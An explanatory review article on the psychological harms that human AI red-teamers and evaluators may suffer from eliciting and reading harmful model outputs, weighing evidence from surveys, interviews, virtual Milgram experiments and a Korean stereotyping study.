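# Harms to AI red-teamers and evaluators from exposure to harmful model outputs

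## Who tests AI models and what they are exposed to

AI red-teamers test an AI model by acting as its adversary and trying to make it produce harmful output before the public does. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US military war games in which some of a force's own members played the enemy. The word "red" comes from the Cold War, when that enemy was the Soviet Union. Computer security teams borrowed the practice, and AI companies took it from them.

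Evaluation is broader than red-teaming. An evaluator is anyone who tests a model or grades its outputs, whether or not they act as an adversary. Some evaluators ask a model a fixed list of questions and grade the answers. Uplift testing is a kind of evaluation that measures how much a model improves a person's ability to carry out a dangerous task, compared with other resources such as web search.

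Two groups of testers face different risks. Those who test for abusive, violent or sexual content spend long hours eliciting and reading it, and the danger to them is mainly psychological. Weapons specialists, such as virologists and nuclear engineers, test what information a model can give about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The text may upset them, but the larger problem is that it may be correct and could help an attacker, so they have duties of secrecy and security.

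### Why a person has to look

Developers cannot list in advance everything a large model will write. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that nobody can find a model's faults simply by inspecting its inner workings, so testers have to converse with it. To learn how a chatbot answers a white supremacist, for example, someone writes to it as a white supremacist would.

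Software does part of this work, but people usually do it first. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal et al., 2024) explains that human testing matters most where no reliable benchmark exists and developers do not yet know what a good one would measure. Its example is the image generator DALL-E 3, where human testers found gaps in the safeguards, including ways to obtain sexually explicit images and images of self-harm. After people had seen these images, OpenAI had a language model write more prompts like the testers' and built automated tests from the result.

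Harm also depends on context, which makes it hard to grade with fixed rules. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red-teaming or work closely with it. One of them, at a large social media platform, said that automated tools misjudged some content and that staff still had to review it by hand. Another pointed out that people label harmful content to train tools that might later do the labelling for them.

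### A testing session

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes a red-teaming session in unusual detail. In this early study at the AI company Anthropic, 324 US crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, attacked the company's chatbots. The models were far weaker than today's, but later accounts describe the same steps.

A session begins with choosing a harm to test. Anthropic's workers picked their own subject, kept to one per conversation, and typed a short description of how they planned to attack the model. Other testers are assigned a subject. A risk-management expert who tested a Chinese government chatbot told Ren and colleagues that he received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the model would reproduce them.

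Next the tester adopts a persona. Gillespie and colleagues mention an online harasser, a sex trafficker, a racist and a terrorist, but also harmless users whom a bad answer could hurt, such as someone with a history of eating disorders who wants dieting advice. A convincing persona can take research. Before testing a model for hate speech, a red-teamer may have to study how hateful groups behave, so exposure can begin before the model produces any output.

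Testers then prompt the model, which for a chatbot usually means holding a conversation. Anthropic asked its workers for conversations of about four turns. After each turn, workers saw two possible replies and chose the more harmful one. Because a model's replies vary by chance, showing two gave workers twice as many opportunities to catch a failure. It also made skimming difficult, because a worker shown two racist answers had to read both to decide which was worse. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined and relied on the workers' own judgement.

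At the end of the conversation, the worker rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they had made the assistant say something bad, so the highest rating went to the worst text. OpenAI asks its outside testers for a fuller record, which commonly includes the prompts and replies, the category of harm, the level of risk, and notes on how the tester chose that level.

In the Anthropic study, each task consisted of five conversations, and workers could do more than one task. The researchers collected 38,961 attacks. About 80% of them came from some 50 people, or roughly 600 attacks each, so an average over all 324 workers would understate the most active workers' exposure.

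According to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*, which draws on a WIRED investigation, hundreds of contractors on a Meta project created accounts for fictitious under-18s. They asked competitors' chatbots about suicide, drugs and sex and copied the replies into spreadsheets. Meta calls this routine safety work. The Decoder's *Meta secretly tested ChatGPT, Gemini, and Character.AI* reports that one round in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts. The project was still running in April 2026, so automation had not yet replaced this kind of manual testing.

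Weapons specialists also prompt, read, grade and record, but their grading takes specialist knowledge. Anyone can recognise a racist insult, but judging whether a laboratory protocol would work takes a domain expert, a specialist whom a developer recruits for such questions. For CBRN risks, OpenAI asks testers in its guidance whether a model changes the speed, accuracy, cost or expertise involved in creating a threat. Ahmad and colleagues expect graders to need more knowledge as models improve. They also warn that red-teaming can create information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could enable harm, so a specialist's notes may need as much protection as the model.

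### Who does the work

Employees of AI companies have the most secure position. They earn a salary and often understand how the models work. However, Gillespie and colleagues observe that employees may not be able to refuse a red-teaming request, and that company norms or a non-disclosure agreement may keep them from raising concerns in public.

Not every insider is senior. Ren and colleagues heard about one team of four part-time interns. On a government project, six junior red-teamers tested a system defended by seventeen senior engineers. In at least one company, men who were uncomfortable with testing for AI-generated pornography moved to other work or left, and managers gave the task to women, whom they considered more "stable" and less likely to quit. This account comes largely from one interviewee, a woman on such a team, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

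Companies also buy testing from outside firms. Some of these firms specialise in security, and others supply large numbers of data workers, often overseas. Meta used the contractor Covalen for its project. Gillespie and colleagues argue that labour protections are harder to assert when a company splits the work across several countries. Contract staff also generally have less job security than the employees of the company whose model they test.

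Crowdworkers have even less protection. Anthropic paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations. These workers received specific warnings and could avoid any topic they disliked. This seems to be unusual, since *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) reports that crowdworkers often get little or no warning of disturbing material. They are also less likely than formal employees to have a human resources department or mental health support. They can decline a task, but they then go without the pay.

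Volunteer red-teamers can quit without losing a job, but they have no employer with a duty to look after them. In 2023, more than 2,000 people, including novices and children, took part in a public red-teaming event at DEF CON, a large hackers' conference. Any protection for them depended on the organisers.

Companies bring in outside experts to test models on particular subjects. OpenAI recruited more than 50 before it released GPT-4 in March 2023, mostly from cybersecurity and from trust and safety, the field that deals with abuse on online platforms. Gillespie and colleagues note that companies often reward these experts with prestige, job opportunities or free use of a model instead of money. Experts with a career elsewhere are probably the testers most able to refuse the work, although nobody seems to have studied this.

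It is hard to say how many people fall into each category. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems. Only nine did any red-teaming, and five of those also did other content work. More than three quarters of respondents were full-time employees, but the researchers recruited through technology companies and their vendors and set out to study people with jobs, so the survey provides little information about crowdworkers or volunteers. *Locating Risk* (2025) suggests that the sensitive share of the work is growing because software is taking over routine labelling, leaving people with work that includes hate speech, trauma-related material and simulating harmful behaviour.

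### Red-teaming and content moderation

Much of the worry about red-teamers comes from the experience of content moderators, who review what users post and decide whether it breaks a platform's rules. Researchers use three terms for the injuries involved.

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relive a traumatic event in intrusive memories, avoid reminders of it, suffer low mood and stay constantly on guard. The trauma need not have happened to them, since the criteria in the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, include repeated exposure through work to details of traumatic events. Secondary traumatic stress means trauma symptoms that come from exposure to other people's suffering rather than from direct danger. Moral injury is lasting guilt or shame after doing, failing to prevent or witnessing something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It does not require fear, so a tester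 who never felt threatened could still be ashamed of how well they had played a child abuser.

The main difference between moderators and red-teamers is that moderators review harmful material other people made, while red-teamers help to make it. OpenAI has people in both roles. The small team described in Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* does moderation, reading disturbing messages written by ChatGPT's users. OpenAI's red-teamers write such messages themselves. Pendse and colleagues call the red-teamer's cycle of playing a malicious user, drawing out harmful outputs and documenting them "interactional labour", and they argue that it carries its own mental health risks.

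Ganguli and colleagues also hired people to read and rate transcripts of other workers' attacks. They compared this reviewing to content moderation and treated it as potentially riskier than carrying out the attacks. They restricted it to a smaller group with whom they had closer contact. One plausible reason reviewing might be riskier is that attackers chose their topics, whereas reviewers had less control over what they saw, although they could preview a transcript and skip it. Writing attacks and lacking control over the material may each do harm, and a given job can involve either or both.

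The jobs also overlap in practice. The risk-management expert in China described red-teaming as much like moderation, but done in advance. Zhang and colleagues caution against deciding too early whether red-teaming is distinct from other content work.

### How the concern arose

Social media companies gradually realised they needed moderators as users and journalists complained about content on their sites. Reports of PTSD among the moderators followed, and then lawsuits against their employers. AI developers later faced the same problem and adopted some of the same labour arrangements. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) reported that outsourced workers in Kenya had filtered toxic text to make ChatGPT safer. By 2022, Anthropic's researchers had the moderators' experience in mind when they consulted trust and safety professionals before designing their study.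 The crowdworkers in that study mostly said they enjoyed the task.

In the *Boston Globe* on January 11, 2024, Evan Selinger, a philosophy professor at the Rochester Institute of Technology, and Brenda Leong, a partner at the law firm Luminos.Law who specialises in AI governance, wrote about their own red-teaming. They described a scene of a dead face swinging from a hand that gripped its hair, which they expected to remember for far too long. They wrote that the work took "a deep emotional toll" and would never be finished. They suggested a motto for red-teamers: "The more sinister your imagination, the better your work." In an interview the following month with WBUR (2024), a Boston radio station, they discussed the toll of the work and some red-teamers' calls for more support.

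Selinger and Leong's essay is a personal account by two professionals who were free to publish under their own names. Many testers are not, because they have signed NDAs or fear losing their next contract, so it is hard to know how representative the two are. Researchers nevertheless draw on the essay. Gillespie and colleagues quote the motto in their call for studies of red-teamers' well-being, and Pendse and colleagues open their paper with the dead face. Pendse and colleagues argue that employers should treat red-teamers' mental health as a matter of workplace safety, and they look to actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators for ways to protect it.

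## How eliciting abusive content can harm the tester

The argument that red-teaming causes its own kind of psychological harm relies mostly on analogy. Pendse and colleagues split interactional labour into four activities and matched each with an older profession, rather than studying red-teamers directly. Red-teamers play malicious people, as actors sometimes do. They have to think about how people might get hurt and about their own part in it, as therapists do. They document what they find, like conflict photographers, and then start again, like content moderators, who always have more material to review.

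All four professions have known psychological hazards, so Pendse and colleagues expect a job that combines their activities to have similar ones. They distinguish red-teaming from moderation because taking part in something distressing can do harm that watching it does not, and they cite research on soldiers who killed and on slaughterhouse workers. Red-teamers only take part in a simulation, however, so the argument also depends on simulated wrongdoing being distressing. To support this, they cite an experiment in virtual reality.

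Pendse and colleagues also cite testimony from red-teamers, but there is less of it than the number of citations suggests. Besides Selinger and Leong's essay, they rely on Gillespie and colleagues, who collected no new data and took their evidence of moral injury from Zhang and colleagues' interviews with 22 content workers. Seven of those workers did any red-teaming, and six of the seven also labelled data. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research co-wrote the Pendse, Gillespie and Zhang papers. The proposed causes of harm are therefore best treated as hypotheses, some much better supported than others.

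### Repeated exposure

Testers may be harmed simply by seeing too much disturbing material. If so, they should develop the symptoms that moderators report, such as intrusive thoughts, poor sleep and hypervigilance, and those who see more should suffer more. Pendse and colleagues cite some evidence of this pattern from a survey of 188 moderators by Spence and colleagues, in which those who saw distressing content more often also had more lasting distress. They also cite Gavin Rees, who has written about journalists handling violent footage sent in by the public and likens such footage to radiation because the harm depends on the dose.

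The effects can carry over into ordinary life. One respondent to Zhang and colleagues' survey could no longer watch certain television programmes or listen to podcasts that involved crimes against children or severe violence. An interviewee in China told Ren and colleagues that a male colleague had left a red team after AI-generated pornography affected his sex life. Another interviewee compared repetitive labelling of harmful content to being the subject of a psychological experiment for an hour or two.

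Some features of red-teaming could make exposure worse. Gillespie and colleagues point out that a red team succeeds by uncovering increasingly harmful material, so a skilled tester will tend to see worse things than a poor one. A content moderator's skill, by contrast, doesn't make the material in their queue worse. Red-teamers must also go back over the worst outputs to document and grade them. Moderators told researchers that they coped by shrinking images and turning off the sound, but someone who tests a voice model has to listen to it.

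Red-teamers may spend less time with harmful material than content moderators do. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, red-teamers spent a median of 15 hours a week with it, while most respondents overall spent 30 to 40, although the survey reached very few red-teamers. If only hours of exposure mattered, red-teaming would probably be less harmful than moderation. If it is as harmful or more so, something other than hours of exposure has to explain why.

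Conflict photographers are an imperfect comparison for red-teamers. They may be shot at and they see people die in front of them, so it is hard to know how much of their trauma comes from documenting what they saw. The journalists Rees had in mind, who watch violent footage at a desk, are a closer match. But they view the material without role-playing, which makes them more like content moderators.

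### Playing a malicious role

A red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues about reading white supremacist blogs, absorbing how people there used language, and bringing what they learned back to the team. A tester who plays a character in this way might keep having the character's thoughts outside work or become less sure of their own beliefs.

Gillespie and colleagues say that a good red-teamer needs an "antagonistic imagination". To plan a convincing attack as a harasser, a tester has to want what a harasser wants, at least during the exercise. They warn that regularly breaking rules for a good purpose could lead to a "loss of self", which sometimes happens to undercover police officers. They cite a law review article about undercover officers who take part in crimes, which provides no evidence about AI testers. The situations are also quite different, since a red-teamer can end the exercise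 by closing a window, while an undercover officer may live under a false identity for months among people who would be dangerous if they found out.

Pendse and colleagues have somewhat better evidence from actors. They cite work by Mark Seton, who uses the term "post-dramatic stress" for the stress that can follow a difficult role. Actors who played patients with depression or advancing cancer for medical trainees to practise on began to have similar symptoms in their own lives. In other cases, actors mistook a character's thoughts for their own or had nightmares about things that had happened only to the character. Some re-enacted parts of a role during psychosis.

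These cases show that a role can keep affecting someone after they stop playing it, but not how often this happens. They also don't show that malicious roles are especially dangerous, since the actors in Seton's example were playing sick people. Depth of immersion may matter more than how malicious the character is. Actors use their voice and body and try to feel what the character feels, whereas many red-teamers type a few messages and move on. Pendse and colleagues also mention moderators who came to share the fringe views in the content they reviewed. Moderators don't play a role, so if testers' beliefs do change, the cause could be reading the content rather than role-playing.

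There is a little evidence from testers themselves. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), Kim, Lim and colleagues asked 20 South Koreans to draw out stereotypes about graduates of universities outside Seoul, a group the participants belonged to. One woman hesitated because the prompts she had to write conflicted with her values, and she felt guilty about inventing experiences of discrimination. *PersonaTeaming* (2026), which describes a tool that builds test prompts around personas, reports that practitioners felt more psychological distance when a persona was written in the third person than in the first. This fits the idea that speaking as the character is part of the burden, but it is only practitioners' impression of a tool.

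### Causing the output

Pendse and colleagues offer two psychological theories of why helping to produce an abusive text might harm a person more than finding the same text in a review queue.

In moral injury, which Brett Litz and colleagues described in a 2009 paper on war veterans, a breach of one's moral beliefs can lead to shame about the kind of person one is. E. Tory Higgins's 1987 self-discrepancy theory concerns the gap between how people see themselves and how they would like to be or think they ought to be. Depending on the kind of gap, people may feel guilt, shame or anxiety.

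The theories make different predictions about a tester who is sure the work is right. Moral injury seems unlikely, because the tester has violated no moral belief. But they might still dislike how easily they came up with the words, because that does not fit how they see themselves. Telling them that the work protects people would not necessarily help, since they already believe it.

Both theories imply that succeeding could be worse for the tester than failing. Zhang and colleagues found that the better workers were at red-teaming a model, the worse they could feel about themselves for making it produce harmful output. Pendse and colleagues drop the "could" and state this as a general rule, which is more than a handful of interviews can support. One red-teamer in the interviews liked working from a prepared list of prompts because of the reassurance that "I didn't come up with this". The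 model's replies might be just as unpleasant either way, so the relief seems to come from not having written the prompts. This is one person's remark, but it may be more informative because it separates the effect of writing the prompts from the effect of reading the replies, which little else in this literature does.

Testers can also feel guilty about harm to real people. A red-teamer told Ren and colleagues about feeling responsible for coworkers' mental harm, and added that everyone just tried to stay strong.

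The strongest evidence that causing harm is worse than seeing it comes from studies of war veterans. Pendse and colleagues cite several in which US veterans who had killed showed more symptoms of PTSD than those who had not, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences and exposure to violence. The control for exposure suggests that killing had an effect beyond that of being near violence. Slaughterhouse workers also have symptoms of PTSD and higher rates of depression and anxiety, which research connects to killing animals.

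Both comparisons are weak evidence about red-teaming. The soldiers killed people, whereas red-teamers kill nobody and do the work to prevent harm. The studies compare people who did something terrible with people who did not, so they don't show whether the effect shrinks or disappears when the act has no victim. Slaughterhouse work can also be physically dangerous and badly paid, and either could make people anxious or depressed. At most, these studies make it plausible that agency matters when the victim is real.

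### Hurting a victim who isn't real

Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the 1960s led people to believe they were giving a stranger electric shocks as punishment for mistakes in a memory test. The stranger, known as the Learner, was an actor. In one version, 65% of the 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts, and almost all of them showed signs of distress. Slater, Antley and colleagues (2006) repeated the procedure in *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments* with a computer-generated woman as the Learner, and every participant knew that neither she nor the shocks were real.

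Each participant sat at a desk with a shock machine, in a room where the virtual scene filled three walls and the floor. They read out a cue word and four possible answers. When the Learner chose wrongly, the participant turned up the voltage and pressed a button, which made a buzzing sound. The Learner gave 20 wrong answers in about ten minutes.

Twenty-three participants could see and hear the Learner. She became increasingly uncomfortable, protested that she had "never agreed to this", and slumped forward at the second-to-last shock. Six of the 23 stopped before the end, and 12 said they had wanted to stop. Their average heart rate rose from 70 beats a minute at rest to 78 late in the session, and they reported more physical signs of stress than before. Near the end, when the Learner failed to answer a question, they waited a median of 23 seconds before marking her wrong, and eight read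 her the question again. In interviews afterwards, all said the experience had given them negative feelings, though for some the feelings came from imagining that it was real.

These results support Pendse and colleagues' point that people can know a victim is artificial and still find it stressful to hurt her. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* (Gonzalez-Franco, Slater and colleagues, 2018) describes a later version of the experiment that also supports this point. In it, 40 male students gave shocks to a virtual man, the Learner, and 20 others read the same words aloud in an empty virtual room. Those facing the Learner put more emphasis on the correct answer, apparently to help him avoid a shock.

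But many red-teamers work with text, so the other 11 participants in Slater and colleagues' study are more relevant to them. These participants saw the Learner only during a few seconds of introductions, after which a screen hid her and her answers appeared as text. All 11 gave every shock, and only one had wanted to stop. None repeated a question, and when she failed to answer near the end, they waited a median of seven seconds.

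Pendse and colleagues say that even these participants showed significant physiological stress compared with their baseline. This holds for skin conductance, a measure of sweating that rises with arousal. Heart rate also rose at the start of the task but was close to its resting level by the end. Neither the changes in heart rate around the shocks nor the change in participants' self-reported stress was statistically significant.

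The cause of the arousal is also unclear. It could have come from the strangeness of the experiment, the researcher sitting beside the participants, or the buzz when they pressed the button. No group did the same task without giving shocks, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hurting someone from the effect of the task. With a group of only 11, a real effect could have gone undetected.

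The text-only Learner sent only answers to a word test and never complained. Slater and colleagues say they do not know what would have happened if she had protested in writing. A red-teamer, by contrast, may read a detailed threat or a description of abuse. We can therefore learn very little about red-teaming from the text-only condition, however we interpret its results.

Another difference applies to both groups. Participants in the experiment hurt a character who reacted to what they did. When a red-teamer gets a chatbot to write racist abuse, the chatbot produces the abuse rather than receiving it, and the tester only imagines the people it might hurt. Abusing a companion chatbot that pleads with the tester to stop would be much closer to Milgram's set-up, and using an image generator that shows the victim's face might be too.

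The experiment also cannot show that any of this causes lasting harm. The distressing part took about ten minutes. Afterwards the Learner reappeared and said that she was fine, and the researchers debriefed participants and checked them for ill effects before they went home. The study was designed so that any distress would pass, and Slater and colleagues report no later follow-up. Pendse and colleagues write that research of this kind has shown "extended states of distress", but a short stress response in a laboratory is not evidence of that. Someone who repeated the exercise every working day for a year might get used to it or get steadily worse, and the data don't show which is more likely.

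### Attacks on the tester's own identity

Companies want testers from groups that are often the targets of abuse, because they notice things that others miss. These testers have to read abuse about themselves. Doing so might make them feel ashamed, relive earlier discrimination, or think less of their group. A red-teamer who spoke to Zhang and colleagues wanted diverse teams but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive material about one's own group could have a long-term effect. Gillespie and colleagues raise the possibility that companies rely unfairly on minority employees to make up for a lack of diversity elsewhere.

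Kim and colleagues' participants became more distressed over a session of at most 45 minutes, and interviews suggest this was partly because they drew on their own lives to write prompts. Older students had told one man that parents in a certain area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities, and he turned this into a scene in which a parent mocks a tutor after an interview. Participants also tried to recall how discrimination had felt and to write prompts that would bring back the same feeling. A tester from outside the group could have written a similar prompt without recalling such an experience.

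One participant found abuse from an AI harder to dismiss than abuse from a single bigot, because the model had learned from what people in general had written. She said that when the AI spoke, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", and she took its output as what other people secretly thought. Moderators reading one user's post would have less reason to react this way.

Some participants found it comforting when a model refused to insult their group. But one man felt ashamed even though all his attacks failed, because he had spent the session trying to get the model to agree that he was inferior.

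Every participant in the study belonged to the targeted group, so there is no direct way to tell how much of the distress came from identity and how much from the task. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which members of a targeted group rated the same conversations as more harmful than outsiders did, but those ratings don't measure whether the raters themselves were harmed. Still, the idea that people are hurt more by insults about themselves needs less defending than most claims in this literature.

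### Work that never ends

Selinger and Leong complained that red-teaming would never be finished. New models keep appearing, and even a single model can behave inconsistently. One worker told Zhang and colleagues about a test that used a prompt to identify which of 100 terms were sexual. Running it four times could produce four different results, and it wasn't clear which was correct.

Pendse and colleagues think eliciting abusive content could cause compassion fatigue, a loss of compassion for others caused by one's work. Their evidence is from therapists and social workers, who are more prone to it when they feel that their work has little effect or has become routine. For red-teamers, they cite Selinger and Leong's testimony.

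Therapists never run out of clients either, but Pendse and colleagues describe trauma therapists who find deep meaning in their work. So the number of remaining cases may matter less than whether the work changes anything. Red-teamers have reasons to doubt that theirs does. Gillespie and colleagues note that nobody outside the companies knows how many of the problems red teams find get fixed. One of Ren and colleagues' interviewees said that on the fifth day of a test his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another had helped break into a weather prediction system, and managers responded by ordering the team to stop its attacks. Neither man linked this to his mental health, but it could plausibly make unpleasant work feel pointless. Some moderators, by contrast, felt best about the job when they learned that they had helped save a child.

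### Secrecy

Non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) may harm testers indirectly, by keeping them from getting help with distress caused by the work. Pendse et al. cite a study of content moderators by Spence et al. in which talking to colleagues was associated with lower distress, while using mental health services was not. This is only a correlation, and moderators who are less distressed may find it easier to talk. But if these conversations do help, a tester who works alone under an NDA lacks the kind of support with the best evidence behind it.

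Being unable to talk about the work may also lead testers to judge themselves more harshly. Moderators who received little recognition and could not discuss their work in public began to feel that being able to do it "meant there was something wrong with them". A red-teamer who is good at thinking like a predator could easily draw the same conclusion if they never hear that colleagues feel this way too.

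An NDA is only one of the barriers to getting support. Gillespie and colleagues observe that people in this kind of work may keep quiet at home to protect their families from the content. Some moderators avoided counsellors for a similar reason, and others feared that the counsellor would report back to their employer. Most of the Chinese companies that Ren and colleagues studied offered no formal psychological support, and workers either relied on each other or kept their feelings to themselves.

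Pendse and colleagues suggest that NDAs usually cover the weaknesses testers find in a model but may not cover how the testers felt. If so, testers from different companies could legally discuss their feelings with each other. But a tester might struggle to explain what was upsetting without saying what the model did, and a cautious contractor might say nothing rather than risk breaching the agreement.

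Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to learn about any harm. Pendse and colleagues recall the 1911 fire at the Triangle Shirtwaist Factory in New York, which killed hundreds of garment workers, by their account, and made dangerous factories a public issue. They doubt that harm to red-teamers will become a public issue in the same way, because psychological injuries are private and stigmatized. Some testers do speak up. In a 2024 DEF CON talk, four red-teamers from Meta asked the audience to "be kind to your red teams". But they were presenting their company's work, and a contractor who had left in distress would probably not have been among the speakers.

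### Reasons to expect less harm

The most obvious reason for optimism is that testers know no one is being hurt. In Slater and colleagues' study, some participants said they could continue only by repeatedly reminding themselves that nothing was really happening. This did not remove the stress, but it seems to have made it bearable. Red-teamers can tell themselves the same thing, and also that their work may protect someone.

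Gonzalez-Franco and colleagues' experiment offers a little evidence that a sense of purpose might help. Before the shocks began, they asked half of the 40 students to list good things about science, things they had in common with scientists, and policies that would help scientists. The other half answered the same questions about being a student. The group that had thought about science reported a smaller rise in stress, about 16 points compared with 29, on a questionnaire about bodily symptoms. They also hesitated longer before the last shocks and seemed to try harder to help the Learner, so they had not stopped caring. But the groups were small, and the researchers came up with their explanation only after seeing the results.

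Many testers find the work worthwhile. Most of the crowdworkers in Anthropic's 2022 study enjoyed it, as Pendse and colleagues acknowledge. Fourteen of Kim and colleagues' 20 participants thought 45 minutes was too short. Several were glad to talk openly about a kind of prejudice that is awkward to discuss in South Korea, and some thought their discomfort would help make AI fairer. But the work can still hurt people who enjoy it. The model's replies hurt and saddened one participant, who was also proud of having produced them. Another said her attack had worked so well that it made her angry.

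Testers may also protect themselves by becoming less emotionally involved. Researchers have found that this tends to happen naturally to moderators over time and appears to help them cope. But one of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees felt both hardened and hypersensitive, and a survey respondent reported less empathy and compassion.

Detachment can also make people worse at the job. An interviewee told Zhang and colleagues that becoming hardened to harmful content "can cloud" a worker's judgement. Kim and colleagues' participants relied on their unease to find the model's faults. When a reply gave them a familiar bad feeling, they took it as a sign that they were close to one and pressed further. A tester who no longer felt that unease might have marked the same reply as safe.

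## What studies have measured

Nobody knows how common PTSD is among AI red-teamers, because no published study appears to have assessed a large sample of them with a validated questionnaire or, better, a clinical interview. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024), another version of Gillespie and colleagues' paper, notes how little empirical research there is on the psychological effects of the work. In 2026, Kim and colleagues still described such research as limited. Ren and colleagues asked their interviewees how they reacted to harmful content and what their employers did to protect them, but 17 interviews are too few to estimate how common PTSD is.

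Three studies have collected quantitative data from people who test models or grade their outputs: a survey of content workers, an experiment, and a questionnaire that Anthropic gave to its own crowdworkers. Across all three, at most 44 testers and graders answered questions about their well-being. Researchers have studied content moderators in larger numbers and with better instruments, but moderators do a different job.

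### Nine red-teamers in a survey of 67

Zhang and colleagues ran their survey and interviews between June and August 2023, when red-teaming was not yet an established full-time profession. Only nine of their 67 respondents did any red-teaming.

The red-teamers were exposed to the material for fewer hours a week and in shorter stretches. They spent a median of 1.5 hours a day on it without a break, compared with 3.5 hours for the whole sample. Their material was no milder, as eight of the nine worked with hate speech and eight with content about self-harm, compared with 78% of the whole sample for each.

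Respondents rated their sleep on a five-point scale, and the average was 3.46, between "fair" and "good". On a seven-point scale for how often they had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts, the average was 2.56, which Zhang and colleagues call rare. People who spent more hours a week with the material tended to sleep worse (a correlation of 0.36), as did people who worked longer without a break (0.43). These correlations correspond to about 13% and 18% of the variation in sleep quality, so most of the variation was related to something else.

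These are averages over all 67 respondents, 58 of whom did no red-teaming. The questions were also very short. Nightmares, flashbacks and intrusive thoughts shared a single item, whereas a PTSD questionnaire would cover each separately, along with avoidance, mood and hypervigilance. An average can also look good when a few people are doing very badly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may favour people who have stayed in content work, so it was unlikely to include anyone who had left because of nightmares.

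The finding that success at red-teaming could worsen people's self-image comes from what workers said, not from these ratings. The paper presents it in one sentence, without the number of workers who felt this way or an explanation of how their skill was judged.

Zhang and colleagues later showed their list of challenges to 14 content workers in two workshops. Psychological and physical symptoms were among the challenges that participants most strongly agreed were real, while moral injury was among the three with the least agreement. This result counts slightly against the theory that moral injury is a central harm of red-teaming, but only one of the 14 described themselves as an AI tester. Most of the others moderated, labelled or designed content, which may give people less reason to feel ashamed than having to play an abuser.

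### Why nine people are too few

All 67 respondents to the survey said they had access to professional support such as therapy, and 48 (72%) used it. Among the nine red-teamers, five (56%) did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that red-teamers underuse professional support and suggest that this is partly because the role is so new.

But a difference of this size could easily be chance. If the nine were a random sample of all red-teamers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all red-teamers who used support would run from roughly 21% to 86%. Any rate in that range could plausibly have produced five users out of nine, and 72% is well inside it.

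Even if red-teamers used support at exactly the same rate as the whole sample, about a quarter of all samples of nine red-teamers would include five or fewer people who used it. If two more of the nine had said they used support, their figure would have been 78%, and the paper might have reported that red-teamers were unusually willing to get help.

The nine were recruited through companies' contacts and referrals, not sampled at random, so the interval understates the uncertainty. Even a real difference would be hard to interpret, because low use of the support sessions might mean that people don't need help or that they can't get it. One interviewee who red-teamed did not feel affected enough to join the sessions, while another worker said they were "not for vendors".

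With only nine red-teamers, the study also could not have ruled out a high rate of PTSD. If a clinician had examined all nine and found no cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would still extend to 34%.

### An experiment with 20 people

Kim and colleagues measured the same people before and after red-teaming, so their results do not depend on comparing testers with workers in other jobs. They chose their 20 participants from 117 people who expressed interest. Applicants had to describe earlier discomfort with stereotypes about universities outside Seoul. The researchers also screened applicants for trauma symptoms and turned away seven who showed signs of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep.

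In sessions of up to 45 minutes, participants made 82 attempts, mostly on ChatGPT, and judged 52 of them successful. They filled in the same questionnaires immediately before and after the task.

| What the questionnaire measured | Change after the task | Effect size (Cohen's d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distress at that moment, from 0 to 100 | Rose | 1.08 |
| Negative affect (unpleasant emotions) | Rose | 1.00 |
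| Stigma consciousness (expecting others to judge one by one's group) | Rose | 0.71 |
| Collective self-esteem (how one values one's group and thinks others value it) | Fell | 0.47 |
| Individual self-esteem | No significant change | |
| Positive affect (pleasant emotions) | No significant change | |

By convention, a d of 0.8 or more is a large effect. Here d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so it describes how consistently people changed, and a small rise that nearly everyone shared could produce a large d. If the changes followed a bell curve, a d of 1.08 would mean that distress rose in about 86% of people, and a d of 0.47 would mean that collective self-esteem fell in about 68%.

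The result for collective self-esteem is the weakest of the four. Its p-value was 0.049, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. Kim and colleagues tested six main outcomes, and testing more outcomes makes it more likely that one will fall below the threshold by chance. With a common correction for six tests, which lowers the threshold to about 0.008, only the other three changes would remain significant.

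Afterward, participants thought that other people valued their group less, and they felt less worthy as members of it. Their own opinion of the group did not change significantly. This pattern fits one participant's remark that the chatbot seemed to speak for the whole world.

Five of the 20 participants (25%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 49%) reacted in ways that worried the researchers, who recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the discriminatory replies instead of contesting them. Others felt drained and ashamed, felt that their future might not turn out well, or felt that personal achievement was out of reach. The researchers offered free counselling for a week afterwards, and no participant reported lasting distress to them. The researchers did not repeat the questionnaires later, so they could not say whether or when participants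 returned to their starting levels.

The main weakness is the lack of a control group. Participants recalled discrimination, wrote hostile prompts, read hostile replies, and worked hard at an unfamiliar task, and any of these could have raised their distress. The questionnaires might also have contributed, because answering questions about prejudice against their university may have made participants more alert to it 45 minutes later.

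Separating these explanations would take at least two more groups of participants. One could read the same chatbot replies without having written the prompts, which would show whether causing the output makes the effect worse. The other could elicit stereotypes about a social group they don't belong to. Neither comparison would be expensive to run, and the first would test the central claim about interactional labour more directly than anything published so far.

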